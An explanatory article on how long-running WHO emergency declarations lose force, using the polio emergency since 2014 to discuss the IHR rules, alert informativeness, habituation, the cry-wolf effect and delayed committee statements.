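# Declaration fatigue: how long-running and repeated emergency declarations lose force

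## What a WHO emergency declaration is and how one ends

Declaration fatigue occurs when emergency declarations draw a weaker response because they have lasted a long time or been issued often. The longest-running case is the World Health Organization (WHO) international emergency over the spread of poliovirus, which has been in force since 5 May 2014. WHO reviews it about every three months and has renewed it each time, so a health minister or a traveller may learn little from another renewal.

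The renewals reported in the news are largely a result of the legal rules that govern WHO emergency declarations.

### The Regulations and the three criteria

WHO's power to declare an emergency comes from the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding agreement under which states report health threats. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the first version in 1969 for six diseases and by 1981 had narrowed it to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) release *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The Assembly asked for a wider revision in 1995 and adopted WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) on 23 May 2005. These replaced the list with an open category, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Someone therefore has to judge whether each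 event counts as an emergency, which a fixed list made unnecessary, and when the emergency is over.

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. WHO's expert committees break this definition into three criteria, all of which must be met. Global Times' *DR Congo Ebola outbreak not considered health emergency of int'l concern* gives the criteria as WHO worded them in June 2019, when a committee considered Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The event must be serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected; it must have implications beyond the affected state's border; and it may require immediate international action. The committee found an emergency in Congo and the region but did not find all three criteria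 met, even though Uganda had confirmed cases the same week. WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 July 2019, three days after a case appeared in Goma, a city with an international airport.

WHO can declare an emergency early because the criteria set no numerical threshold and much of the test concerns what might happen. When it declared the present Ebola epidemic an emergency on 17 May 2026, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention had recorded 246 suspected cases and 65 deaths in one remote Congolese province, according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026). WHO noted significant uncertainty about how many people were infected and how far the virus had spread. The words "sudden, unusual or unexpected" describe such an outbreak well, but they describe the polio emergency less well because it is in its thirteenth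 year. This is one reason some experts want the polio emergency to end.

### Reporting a case is not declaring an emergency

A common account holds that a case of wild polio is automatically a PHEIC, along with smallpox, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. The text of the Regulations does not support this. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the amended articles, and the four diseases appear there in Annex 2, the instrument that states use to decide what they must report. A single case of any of the four obliges a state to notify WHO. For another group, which includes cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, the state first works through four questions:

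- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the state must notify WHO. The same questions apply to any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause.

All of this concerns events that *may* constitute a PHEIC, which the state must report within 24 hours of its own assessment. WHO's Director-General decides separately, under Article 12, whether an event *is* a PHEIC. The 2005 Regulations had been in force for almost seven years when WHO declared polio a PHEIC in May 2014. Wild polio had paralysed children in each of those years, so a case was not automatically a PHEIC.

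Treating wild polio as a PHEIC by definition wrongly implies that only eradication could end the emergency. Under the rules, the Director-General could end it while the virus still circulates if he judged that the event no longer met the definition. Afghanistan and Pakistan would still have to report every wild case.

### Who decides, and what runs out after three months

The Director-General first forms a preliminary view and consults the state where the event is occurring. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours on whether it is a PHEIC, the question still goes forward for a determination. The Emergency Committee then becomes involved. The Director-General selects its members for each event, mostly from a standing roster of experts, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state.

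The Director-General makes the decision after the committee gives its views. Article 12 requires him to consider the committee's advice, the information from the state, the scientific evidence and an assessment of the risk. He usually follows the committee's advice but does not have to. In July 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a PHEIC for mpox although nine committee members opposed a declaration and six favoured one.

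After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states on the handling of travellers, cargo and goods. These can be quite specific. Under WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025), countries with the highest-risk strains should ensure that residents receive a dose of vaccine between four weeks and 12 months before they travel abroad, and should restrict the departure of anyone without proof of vaccination.

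Temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them, for up to three months at a time. The emergency itself has no expiry date and does not need renewing, though journalists write that WHO has "renewed" one. It continues until the Director-General, after hearing the committee and consulting the affected states, decides that the event no longer meets the definition of a PHEIC. The Assembly added this ground for termination to Article 12 only in 2024. An affected state may also propose termination and argue for it before the committee.

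An exit criterion is a condition, stated in advance, under which an alert ends. The Regulations contain only one, which is that the event no longer meets the definition of an emergency. That definition includes no numbers, and no article sets a case count or a period without cases after which an emergency must end.

Article 15 appears to set a time limit by barring temporary recommendations from continuing past the second World Health Assembly after WHO determines that an emergency exists. The Assembly meets every May, and for polio the second meeting was in 2015. Yet the Director-General extended the polio recommendations again from 21 August 2026, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). Such extensions are hard to reconcile with a plain reading of the article, unless each later finding that the emergency continues counts as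 a new determination.

Under the Regulations, WHO can also issue standing recommendations, which are longer-lasting advice on a specific, continuing health risk and do not require a PHEIC to be in force. The Director-General seeks the views of a separate expert body, the Review Committee, and submits the recommendations to the next Health Assembly. WHO has used standing recommendations for mpox, where they remained in effect after the emergency ended. Article 15 also allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations after a PHEIC has ended, in order to prevent or detect a recurrence. WHO can therefore still advise states after an emergency ends, and anyone who defends a long emergency on legal grounds has to address this.

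### The level above

Until recently, the PHEIC was the only level of formal alarm. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted amendments that created a higher level, the pandemic emergency. They entered into force on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 states party to the Regulations. A pandemic emergency is a PHEIC in which a communicable disease meets four further conditions. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several states, exceeding the capacity of their health systems to respond, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, though for each of these a high risk is enough. It must also require rapid international action involving whole governments and whole societies. The Director-General first determines whether a PHEIC exists and, if so, whether it is also a pandemic emergency.

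The new level changes less in law than its name suggests. Under the amended articles, as the European Commission reproduced them, WHO must coordinate the response and work for fair access to vaccines, tests and medicines during any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency". Within the Regulations, the higher level mainly tells the world that an emergency is worse than other PHEICs. WHO has not yet used it for either current emergency. The polio committee unanimously rejected it in October 2025, at its first meeting under the new rules, and WHO said in May 2026 that the Ebola outbreak did not meet the criteria.

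### A legal act and a public signal

A declaration thus does two jobs, and much of the argument over long emergencies comes from treating them as one. Legally, it allows WHO to issue temporary recommendations and to share with other states information that an affected state reported in confidence. These legal effects stay the same however long the declaration lasts.

A declaration is also a public signal meant to get the attention of governments, donors and the public. The Regulations do not describe this function, but WHO relies on it openly. When Tedros kept the Ebola emergency in place on 18 November 2026, he called on governments and partners to scale up the response and "raise the resources needed to protect communities", as Anews reported in *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026). Money was short, and some Congolese health workers had reportedly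 gone unpaid since August, according to Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency*. WHO (2026) announced the updated recommendations, the legal product of the same committee meeting, nine days after Tedros's call.

WHO has not always been comfortable with this second job. During the Ebola epidemic of 2018 to 2020, Tedros said that raising money would be an inappropriate reason to declare an emergency. In April 2019 the committee on that epidemic advised against a declaration because it saw "no added benefit" in one. The benefit of a declaration is not among the three criteria, which concern only the event itself.

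In a long emergency, a declaration can have legal effect without telling people much that is new. To keep the advice on vaccinating travellers in force, the Director-General has to extend it every three months, whether or not the danger has changed, unless he moves to standing recommendations. Each extension is then reported as news. Daily Pakistan called the August 2026 measures "fresh" in its headline, but its article described another three months of restrictions that Pakistan already faced. The extension had a definite legal effect, but how much people learned from it depends on whether they could have predicted it.

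### Nine emergencies, two of them in force

WHO has declared nine PHEICs. The lengths below are in completed months, and for the two that continue they run to late November 2026.

| Emergency | Start | End | Length in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | 15 |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | In force | 150 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | 19 |
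| Zika virus and associated disorders | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | 9 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | 11 |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | 39 |
| Mpox, multi-country outbreak | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | 9 |
| Mpox, Africa | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | 12 |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | In force | 6 |

The polio emergency has lasted longer than the other eight combined. Among the seven that have ended, the median length is a year, and only COVID-19 lasted more than twenty months. So far, then, evidence about how twelve years of continuous alarm affect an audience has to come from polio or from outside the WHO system.

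The list records WHO's decisions and does not rank outbreaks by severity. WHO convened no Emergency Committee for the cholera epidemic in Haiti, and it never declared a PHEIC for MERS, a coronavirus disease that reached more than twenty countries. The end dates also do not always mark the end of an outbreak. WHO closed the 2019 Ebola emergency because the outbreak was over, but it closed the second mpox emergency while the disease was still a serious problem in Africa. According to *DSÖ'den kritik M Çiçeği kararı* in the Turkish newspaper Star, WHO stressed that lifting the status did not mean the mpox outbreak was over and that countries should keep responding.

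The Ebola emergency was clearly still in force after the committee's November 2026 meeting. The polio committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to *Public Health Emergency Status*, a page kept by the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, the partnership that runs the vaccination effort. The review that led to the August extension again found unanimously that the polio emergency continued. That extension covered the three months to 21 November 2026, but the emergency status does not end when the advice expires.

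Polio and Ebola are both PHEICs, with the same legal status, but the outbreaks differ greatly in size. By the polio committee's August review, Afghanistan and Pakistan had reported four cases of wild polio in 2026, along with continuing detections of the virus in sewage and other environmental samples. In November, Ebola was infecting between 400 and 500 people a week, and the total had passed 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths. Ebola already had the same status in May, based on 246 suspected cases. The status alone therefore does not show how large an outbreak is or whether it is getting better or worse.

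## Three ways an alarm loses force

Signal decay occurs when, over time, people learn less from a declaration or do less in response to it. It can result from information loss, habituation or the cry-wolf effect. Information loss occurs when an alert stays on regardless of conditions, so that seeing it no longer changes what anyone should believe. Habituation occurs when people react less to a stimulus because it has been repeated, whether or not it was accurate. The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to a warning because they judged earlier warnings false.

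Each of these can occur without the others. Drivers may notice and believe a permanent rockfall sign on a mountain road but learn nothing from it about today's risk. A smoker may accept that the warning on the packet is accurate and no longer notice it. When a car alarm goes off at night, the neighbours hear it but assume that nobody is stealing anything. These cases need different remedies, since a louder car alarm would not persuade the neighbours that there was a theft. A survey that found only that people had stopped reacting could not show which remedy was needed.

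### An alert that stays on whatever happens

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much an alert can lose by staying on. Suppose that a danger is present in 10% of weeks. An alert comes on in 90% of the dangerous weeks, which is its hit rate, and in 10% of the safe ones, which is its false alarm rate. Over 1,000 weeks this gives:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
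|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Alert off | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 weeks with an alert are dangerous, so an alert raises the probability of danger from 10% to 50%. In symbols:

P(danger given alert) = (hit rate × prior) / (hit rate × prior + false alarm rate × (1 − prior)) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 50%

The prior is the probability of danger before anyone looks at the alert, here 10%. Silence lowers that probability to about 1.2%, since only 10 of the 820 silent weeks are dangerous.

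Now suppose the alert stays on permanently. Its hit rate rises to 100%, but so does its false alarm rate. The formula then gives 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90), or 10%, which is the probability people would have assumed without the alert, so even listeners who pay attention and trust it learn nothing from it.

Information loss is therefore a property of the alert, and an observer can look for it without studying anyone's reactions, by checking whether the alert was on more often in dangerous periods than in safe ones. That requires some safe periods, and the polio emergency has had none, because wild virus has circulated throughout. Quieter periods offer partial evidence. WHO's *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) recorded that wild polio transmission had fallen to low levels, with no new case since January of that year, and the emergency stayed in force. This is consistent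 with an alert that stays on regardless of conditions, but also with one that will end once the virus stops circulating.

The remedy is to make the alert change with the danger, for example by setting criteria for ending it or using graded levels. Publicizing an alert that never changes would only spread an uninformative signal to more people.

### What a 45th renewal adds

The polio committee reviewed the emergency 45 times between its declaration and August 2026. Each review left the emergency in force, an outcome called a "renewal" here.

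Laplace's rule of succession gives a forecast from a record like this. It starts by treating every long-run chance of renewal as equally likely, then updates on the record. After *n* renewals in *n* reviews, the probability of another is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 45 renewals in 45 reviews, that probability is 46/47, or 97.9%, which leaves a 1/47 chance that the declaration ends at the next review.

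In information theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. The next renewal would therefore carry about 0.03 bits and an ending about 5.6. On the same assumptions, the first renewal carried one bit, and the first six together carried more than half of the information in all 45.

The rule treats the reviews as independent, with the same unknown chance of renewal each time. But the committee returns every three months to the same slowly changing outbreak, knowing its last decision. Daily Pakistan reported that by the August review, 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive for wild virus in 2026. Anyone who knew this could have predicted renewal with much more than 98% confidence, and at 99.9% a renewal carries only 0.0014 bits of information. The rule also doesn't account for future changes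 in the outbreak. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) mentions targets of interrupting endemic wild polio transmission in 2026 and stopping outbreaks of type 2 vaccine-derived virus by 2028. If countries met them, the chance of the declaration ending would rise well above 1 in 47, however many times it had been renewed.

The decimals are therefore not very reliable, but the imbalance holds in any model where renewal is nearly certain. A renewal then provides almost no information, and an ending provides a great deal. The calculation measures only how surprising the decision is, not the danger or the value of keeping the vaccination advice in force.

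### Status alerts and change alerts

A status alert indicates that a danger exists, while a change alert indicates that the danger has just grown or shrunk. A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is a status alert, which is why Ebola's designation stayed the same as the outbreak grew. A headline that calls an extension "fresh" presents a status alert as a change alert.

Replacing all status alerts with change alerts would create other problems. A traveller planning a first trip to Karachi needs to know current conditions and may never have seen last year's notice of a change. The absence of a change alert could also mean that the danger is steady, that there is no danger, or that the system is broken. In a long emergency, people need both a standing record that anyone can look up and a separate notice when conditions change.

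WHO's reviews already contain material for such notices. According to Daily Pakistan, the August assessment described fewer cases and positive samples, and some early improvement after an audit of the Karachi programme. It also estimated that vaccinators were still not reaching about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. None of this changed the emergency status, so a reader who saw only that the emergency continued would have missed these findings.

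### Habituation

Habituation can weaken the response to an alert that still carries information. *Habituation Revisited* (Rankin, Abrams and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard modern definition, "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" (quoted in the scoping review *Habituation to pain*). The definition excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles.

The exclusion matters because a tired receptor also produces a weaker response. *Unlearned Adaptive Behaviors*, a textbook chapter, explains how to tell habituation from fatigue. Someone who has got used to sneezes will startle again at a cough, but someone whose receptors are fatigued will react little to the cough as well. A similar test works for alarms. If people respond again when the sender changes the sound or the wording, while the danger and the sender's record stay the same, habituation probably explains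 the earlier weak response.

Researchers have found the same patterns in how very different organisms respond to repeated stimuli. *Learning in Plants*, a review of work on the sensitive plant *Mimosa pudica*, reports that the response fades faster when the stimulus is weak or comes at short intervals, and that the loss spreads to similar stimuli. The response recovers after a long enough pause, and a strong new stimulus can restore it at once, although this works less well with repeated use. *Analysis of Habituation Learning in Mealworm Pupae (Tenebrio molitor)* adds that after several rounds of repetition and rest, the response falls faster or further. Pausing an alarm or changing its sound may therefore also become less effective with repeated use, which is a reason to prefer fewer repetitions.

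Changing where people encounter the alarm might also help. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, review evidence that an animal's indifference to a stimulus can be tied to the setting where it developed. *Habituation* (2023) disputes psychologists' traditional view that habituation is non-associative (that the animal learns no link between the stimulus and anything else). It also calls for a common test, because without one it is hard to say which training procedure produced more habituation.

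It is uncertain how far this applies to emergency declarations. The laboratory stimuli are simple and usually come at much shorter intervals, whereas polio renewals come about four times a year, amid other news. A warning that stays on a control-room screen all day is more like the laboratory stimuli.

### The cry-wolf effect and two measures of false alarms

In the cry-wolf effect, people notice the warning but trust it less because they have raised their estimate of how often it is wrong. For the alert in the table, a listener who comes to believe that it goes off in 40% of safe weeks, instead of 10%, will estimate a 20% chance of danger after an alert, instead of 50%. If 40% is correct, the listener should react less. If the real figure is still 10% and a chance run of false alarms has misled the listener, they will give the alert too little weight.

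Even a warning that is wrong half the time can be worth obeying. If being caught outside is 20 times as bad as the inconvenience of taking shelter, sheltering is the better choice whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5%. People who ignore such a warning may be making a mistake even though they have judged its record correctly.

If people respond less after false alarms but not after the same number of true ones, the cause is the cry-wolf effect rather than habituation, which would lower the response in both cases. With the cry-wolf effect, a new siren should also fail to restore the response if the same distrusted office operates it.

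Two measures of false alarms have confusingly similar names. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that the event does not follow (90 of 180 in the table, or 50%). The false alarm rate is the share of periods without the event that had a warning (90 of 900, or 10%). Specialists can make mistakes here too. *Corrigendum* (2009), a note in the journal *Weather and Forecasting* on the difference between the terms, also corrects its authors' earlier table of forecasts and events, which reversed the usual layout.

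People mostly experience the false alarm ratio, the share of alerts that are false, because few of them count the quiet weeks. This ratio depends on how rare the danger is as well as how good the detector is. If the danger were present in only 1% of weeks, the same alert would come on in 108 weeks out of 1,000, and 99 of those alerts (92%) would be false, even though the false alarm rate, the share of safe weeks with an alert, would still be 10%.

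In 1884, Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps reported his tornado predictions for the spring. He had predicted a tornado 100 times and been wrong 72 times, a false alarm ratio of 72%. His false alarm rate, the share of cases without a tornado in which he had predicted one, was only 2.6%, because 2,752 of his 2,803 cases had no tornado. Tornadoes occurred in under 2% of all cases but in 28% of those where he predicted one, so his tornado predictions were informative even though most of them were wrong.

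The direct remedy for the cry-wolf effect is to issue fewer false alarms, but a forecaster who warns less readily will miss more events. In a temperature example from the guide *Common Verification Methods*, a forecaster could have caught all but one of the missed extreme lows by forecasting ten degrees too low, but would also have predicted many extremes that never came. Where the danger is grave, it may be better to keep the warning threshold and explain after a false alarm why the warning was reasonable.

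Neither measure is much use for a single long alert. If the polio emergency counts as one warning, it was a true one, so its false alarm ratio is zero. The cry-wolf effect could still arise if people decided that polio had never been an emergency, but the length of the alert would not be the cause.

### Money, effort and public interest

Some declines in response look like signal decay but have other causes. Donor fatigue is a fall in giving to a need that continues. In October 2026 Mohamed Janabi, WHO's regional director for Africa, warned that funding constraints were forcing countries to concentrate polio campaigns on the areas at highest risk (Ake, 2026, *World Polio Day*). Extra vaccination rounds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had no funding at all. Donors might have tired of polio, or they might have had smaller budgets. PAHO's *Polio Bulletin (Year 40, 37-38)* (2025) reported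 a year earlier that the eradication initiative had listed a possible fall in donor support among geopolitical shifts affecting all global health work. Attributing the shortage to the age of the declaration would require evidence that donors cut funding for polio more than for comparable programmes with no declaration. The response had not collapsed, since campaigns in 22 African countries reached more than 168 million children between January and September 2026.

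People can also become exhausted from complying with measures. This resembles muscle fatigue, which psychologists distinguish from habituation. A trader who has obeyed months of travel restrictions may notice every extension and believe it, but be unable to afford another lost trip. If exhaustion is the cause, people are likely to abandon the most burdensome measures first and keep following the easier ones. Lighter rules or financial help would then improve compliance more than a better alert would.

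Public interest in a problem can fade even when no alerts are issued. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about the problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are confident that it can be solved quickly. People gradually realise how much they would have to give up for a solution, and their interest declines. Finally, the problem gets less attention for a long period, with occasional revivals of interest. Downs thought that interest declined because some people became discouraged, others suppressed a threatening thought and others grew bored, while public attention shifted to a newer issue.

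Gupta (2015) calls the stages the most recognised part of the model, but Downs also described the problems that tend to go through them. These problems hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not, or are no longer, exciting. Polio fits the first and third descriptions better than the second. Downs was writing about domestic issues in the United States, so his model may not apply to an international emergency. If it does, a fall in press coverage of polio since 2014 would not by itself show that the declaration had lost force, because interest might have fallen just as fast without the declaration.

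Downs drew the cycle from his own perception of events. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested it against 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Where activity peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, it was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. Organisational change is an indirect measure of attention, and an agency may survive through inertia. Downs had expected institutions created at the height of concern to outlast it. A committee that meets every three months may be one of them, so its regular reviews are not evidence that the public is still paying attention.

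### Three smoke detectors

A household smoke detector's low-battery alert can lose force in two of these ways at once. The detector chirps about once a minute, and the chirp is accurate. After a few weeks the residents have habituated and no longer hear it, while a guest notices it within minutes. The chirp has also become a predictable status alert, because the residents learned on the first day that the battery was low. A different sound would regain their attention for a while but give them no new information.

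In another house, the detector goes off whenever someone burns the toast. The residents hear it at once and reach for a towel, which is the cry-wolf effect. If this happens once a week and the house has one fire in ten years, about 99.8% of the alarms are false. Moving the detector away from the toaster would reduce false alarms but might delay the warning of a kitchen fire. The detector is working, since there is smoke each time, and its alarms are false only as warnings of a house fire. A dispute over whether an authority cried wolf can likewise depend on what it was warning about.

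Now imagine a fire that smoulders under a house for a week while the detector rings continuously. The alarm is true the whole time, so nobody has reason to distrust it. But after the first hour, the residents learn nothing more from the ringing about where the fire is or whether it is spreading. They cannot tell whether the detector would stop if the smoke cleared, because one with a stuck switch would sound the same while the fire burns. They would learn more from a firefighter who came out every hour to tell them which rooms were burning.

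## The polio emergency since 2014 and the case for ending it

WHO's polio emergency is the closest real example of a declaration kept in force throughout a long crisis. According to WHO's *Poliovirus IHR Emergency Committee*, it began on 5 May 2014, a week after the polio Emergency Committee first met, and at first covered only wild poliovirus. The emergency status then stayed the same while yearly wild polio cases ranged from six to 176 and WHO added a second group of viruses.

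### Why WHO declared an emergency

Polio paralyses only about one in 200 people it infects, so the virus can spread far before anyone notices. WHO attributed about 60% of the cases in 2013 to international spread and suspected that adult travellers as well as children were carrying the virus. In the first months of 2014, normally the quiet season for polio, the virus crossed from Pakistan into Afghanistan, from Syria into Iraq and from Cameroon into Equatorial Guinea. The committee feared that further spread in the high season could undo a campaign that had come close to eradicating the disease. There were 359 cases in nine countries that year.

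WHO gave its strictest advice to the countries that were exporting the virus. It asked their heads of state or government to declare polio a national public health emergency, and to ensure that residents and long-term visitors of all ages were vaccinated before going abroad and carried an international certificate as proof. Other infected countries had only to encourage vaccination. The advice had become more detailed by December 2019, the date of WHO's *Statement of the Twenty-Third IHR Emergency Committee Regarding the International Spread*. People leaving at short notice were to receive a dose by departure, and governments were to track how many travellers had crossed the border unvaccinated and report regularly to the Director-General.

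This advice has numerical exit criteria for individual countries, but the committee has published none for ending the emergency as a whole. A country counts as infected until at least 12 months after the onset of its latest polio case, plus one month for testing and reporting. It then counts as vulnerable for another 12 months, so the advice stops applying altogether only after about 25 months without a new case. The committee can ask for more where surveillance is poor. A country can drop the travel measures sooner, after six months without new infections, if it documents good vaccination campaigns in all its high-risk areas.

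As a result, the country lists change while the emergency continues. TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British notice for travellers and clinics, listed 21 countries and territories, including Australia, Indonesia and Kenya, whose polio status had changed at the committee's 46th meeting on 30 September 2026. A nurse advising a traveller to Nairobi had a reason to read that list, even if she could have guessed that the emergency would continue, as it did. TravelHealthPro still presented polio as a PHEIC after WHO published the committee's statement on 13 November.

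### A second group of viruses

The oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where many children are unvaccinated, that virus can pass from one child to another long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. The resulting strains are called circulating vaccine-derived polioviruses (cVDPV), and most of the recent outbreaks involve type 2.

The committee had begun to review these strains by its seventh meeting, in November 2015. Countries then withdrew the type 2 component from the routine oral vaccine, finishing on 1 May 2016. This removed the source of new type 2 strains but left younger children with little gut immunity to the type 2 virus already circulating. In its report on the committee's next meeting, Infection Control Today noted that any further spread of type 2 would now count as a public health emergency. By December 2019 the Director-General's formal determination covered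 both wild and vaccine-derived virus.

The emergency was declared over wild polio, but vaccine-derived polio, which was added later, soon caused more cases. WHO counted 378 type 2 vaccine-derived cases in 2019. Its *Statement of the Twenty-Seventh Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) listed 1,009 counted so far for 2020, compared with 140 wild cases. This was partly because health workers fought type 2 outbreaks with the old type 2 vaccine, which could start new outbreaks. Tedros called this a vicious cycle when he opened the committee's meeting in June 2020.

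The emergency status had a practical use for novel OPV2, a redesigned vaccine that was less likely to seed outbreaks. During a PHEIC, WHO can recommend an unlicensed product under its Emergency Use Listing procedure, and it did so for this vaccine. Anyone who wanted to end the emergency in 2020 or 2021 therefore had to explain what would happen to novel OPV2. This is largely no longer a problem, because WHO fully prequalified the vaccine in December 2023.

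The wider scope also made the emergency harder to end. By November 2021 the world had gone nine months without a new wild case, but type 2 vaccine-derived virus had caused 420 cases that year and 30 countries were on the infected list. WHO has good reason to treat the viruses together, since they cause the same paralysis and the same vaccination teams fight them. But a single emergency status now covers two epidemics, and one can shrink while the other grows. Separate determinations would have let WHO end one emergency while keeping the other, and forced it to explain each on its own evidence.

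### Case numbers under an unchanged status

The table shows how many people wild poliovirus type 1 (WPV1) paralysed each year. The emergency was in force from May 2014 onward.

| Year | WPV1 cases |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 359 |
| 2015 | 74 |
| 2016 | 37 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2018 | 33 |
| 2019 | 176 |
| 2020 | 140 |
| 2021 | 6 |
| 2022 | 30 |
| 2023 | 12 |
| 2024 | 99 |
| 2025 | 52 |
| 2026 | 29 reported at the meeting of 30 September |

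The last figure will probably rise. In January 2020 WHO had counted 137 cases for 2019, but late test results raised the total to 176, according to its *Statement of the Twenty-Sixth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2020).

Cases fell by a factor of 60 between 2014 and 2021 and then rose sixteenfold by 2024. The emergency status did not reflect either change, but the committee's statements contained the relevant information, sometimes well before it showed in the case counts. When the committee met in August 2023, Pakistan had reported two cases and 15 positive environmental samples (mostly sewage) that year, according to WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-sixth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023). By the December meeting there were only six cases, but positive samples had risen to 82, of which 60 came from September to November. WHO's *Statement following the Thirty-seventh Meeting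 of the IHR Emergency Committee for Polio* (2023) also described new transmission in Karachi, Peshawar, the Quetta area and around Islamabad after a period with no detections. WHO published this useful evidence of a change in the danger under a status that had not changed for nine years. The large rise in cases followed in 2024.

The events of 2021 and early 2022 show why the committee distrusts low case counts. When it met in November 2021, it knew of only two wild cases that year, both from January. In September, every sewage sample Pakistan had assessed was negative, for the first time since testing began there. Then wild polio appeared in Malawi on 19 November, just over two weeks after the meeting, and in Mozambique the following March. According to WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-second Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2022), genetic sequencing traced both viruses to a single importation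 from Pakistan or Afghanistan between July 2019 and December 2020. The Malawi and Mozambique lines had then evolved separately for about a year before detection, so wild virus had been spreading unnoticed in southeastern Africa during some of the best months the eradication campaign had recorded.

Something similar may have happened in 2026. WHO's August statement listed only four wild cases for the year, and Daily Pakistan reported the committee's warning that falling numbers did not prove that vaccination campaigns were good enough. But the committee had met in May, so the count was probably three months old when it was published, and by the next meeting it had reached 29.

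### Late statements and missing months

Until 2023, WHO usually published the committee's conclusions within three weeks. The *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) appeared eight days after the meeting. The *Statement of the fortieth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) took 27 days, and the *Statement of the 42nd meeting of Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025) took 41. The delay grew again in 2026. Vax Before Travel's *30 Countries At-Risk For Poliovirus Transmission* (2026) gives the meeting and publication dates for January, and TravelHealthPro gives the later publication dates.

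| Meeting | Held | Statement published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | 14 October 2020 | 22 October 2020 | 8 |
| 30th | 3 November 2021 | 23 November 2021 | 20 |
| 34th | 25 January 2023 | 2 February 2023 | 8 |
| 37th | 12 December 2023 | 22 December 2023 | 10 |
| 40th | 6 November 2024 | 3 December 2024 | 27 |
| 42nd | 18 June 2025 | 29 July 2025 | 41 |
| 44th | 14 January 2026 | 4 March 2026 | 49 |
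| 45th | 14 May 2026 | 25 August 2026 | 103 |
| 46th | 30 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 44 |

The delay could mean that WHO itself now treats the renewals as routine. Staff shortages or a longer clearance process would produce the same delay, so the dates alone do not establish declaration fatigue inside the organisation. But when a statement arrives after 103 days, even readers who take the emergency seriously learn of changes too late.

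The delays also raise a legal question, because temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. On several occasions the next extension seems to have come too late:

- The Director-General extended the advice from 19 December 2019, which covered the period to 19 March 2020. The committee did not meet until 26 March.
- An extension from 3 July 2020 ran to 3 October, and the next took effect on 19 October. That one ran out on 19 January 2021, and the committee met on 1 February.
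- An extension took effect on 28 March 2024, according to Precision Vaccinations' *Polio Health Emergency Extended Through June 2024* (2024), and so ran to 28 June. PAHO's *Polio Bulletin (Year 39, 31-32)* (2024) dates the next meeting to 8 July.
- WHO announced the outcome of the January 2026 meeting on 4 March. Three months from that date ended in early June, but the next extension took effect on 21 August, some eleven weeks later.

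The date of the last extension is in doubt, because the Global Polio Eradication Initiative gives it as May 2026. An extension from May would close the gap in the summer, but it would have run out by the end of August, leaving another gap before the committee next met on 30 September.

The first 44 meetings could each have produced at most three months of advice, or 132 months in all, but more than 147 months passed between 5 May 2014 and 21 August 2026. This suggests that the advice was out of force for about 15 months in total, unless the Director-General also extended it between meetings.

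WHO does not appear to have acknowledged that its travel recommendations ever lapsed. In October 2020 the Director-General "extended" recommendations that, by a simple count of days, had expired 16 days earlier. The emergency continued throughout, and governments could keep their own vaccination rules, so the gaps may have made no difference to travellers. If so, they weaken one argument for the long emergency, that WHO must keep it going so that the travel advice never lapses.

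### What the committee has said about its length

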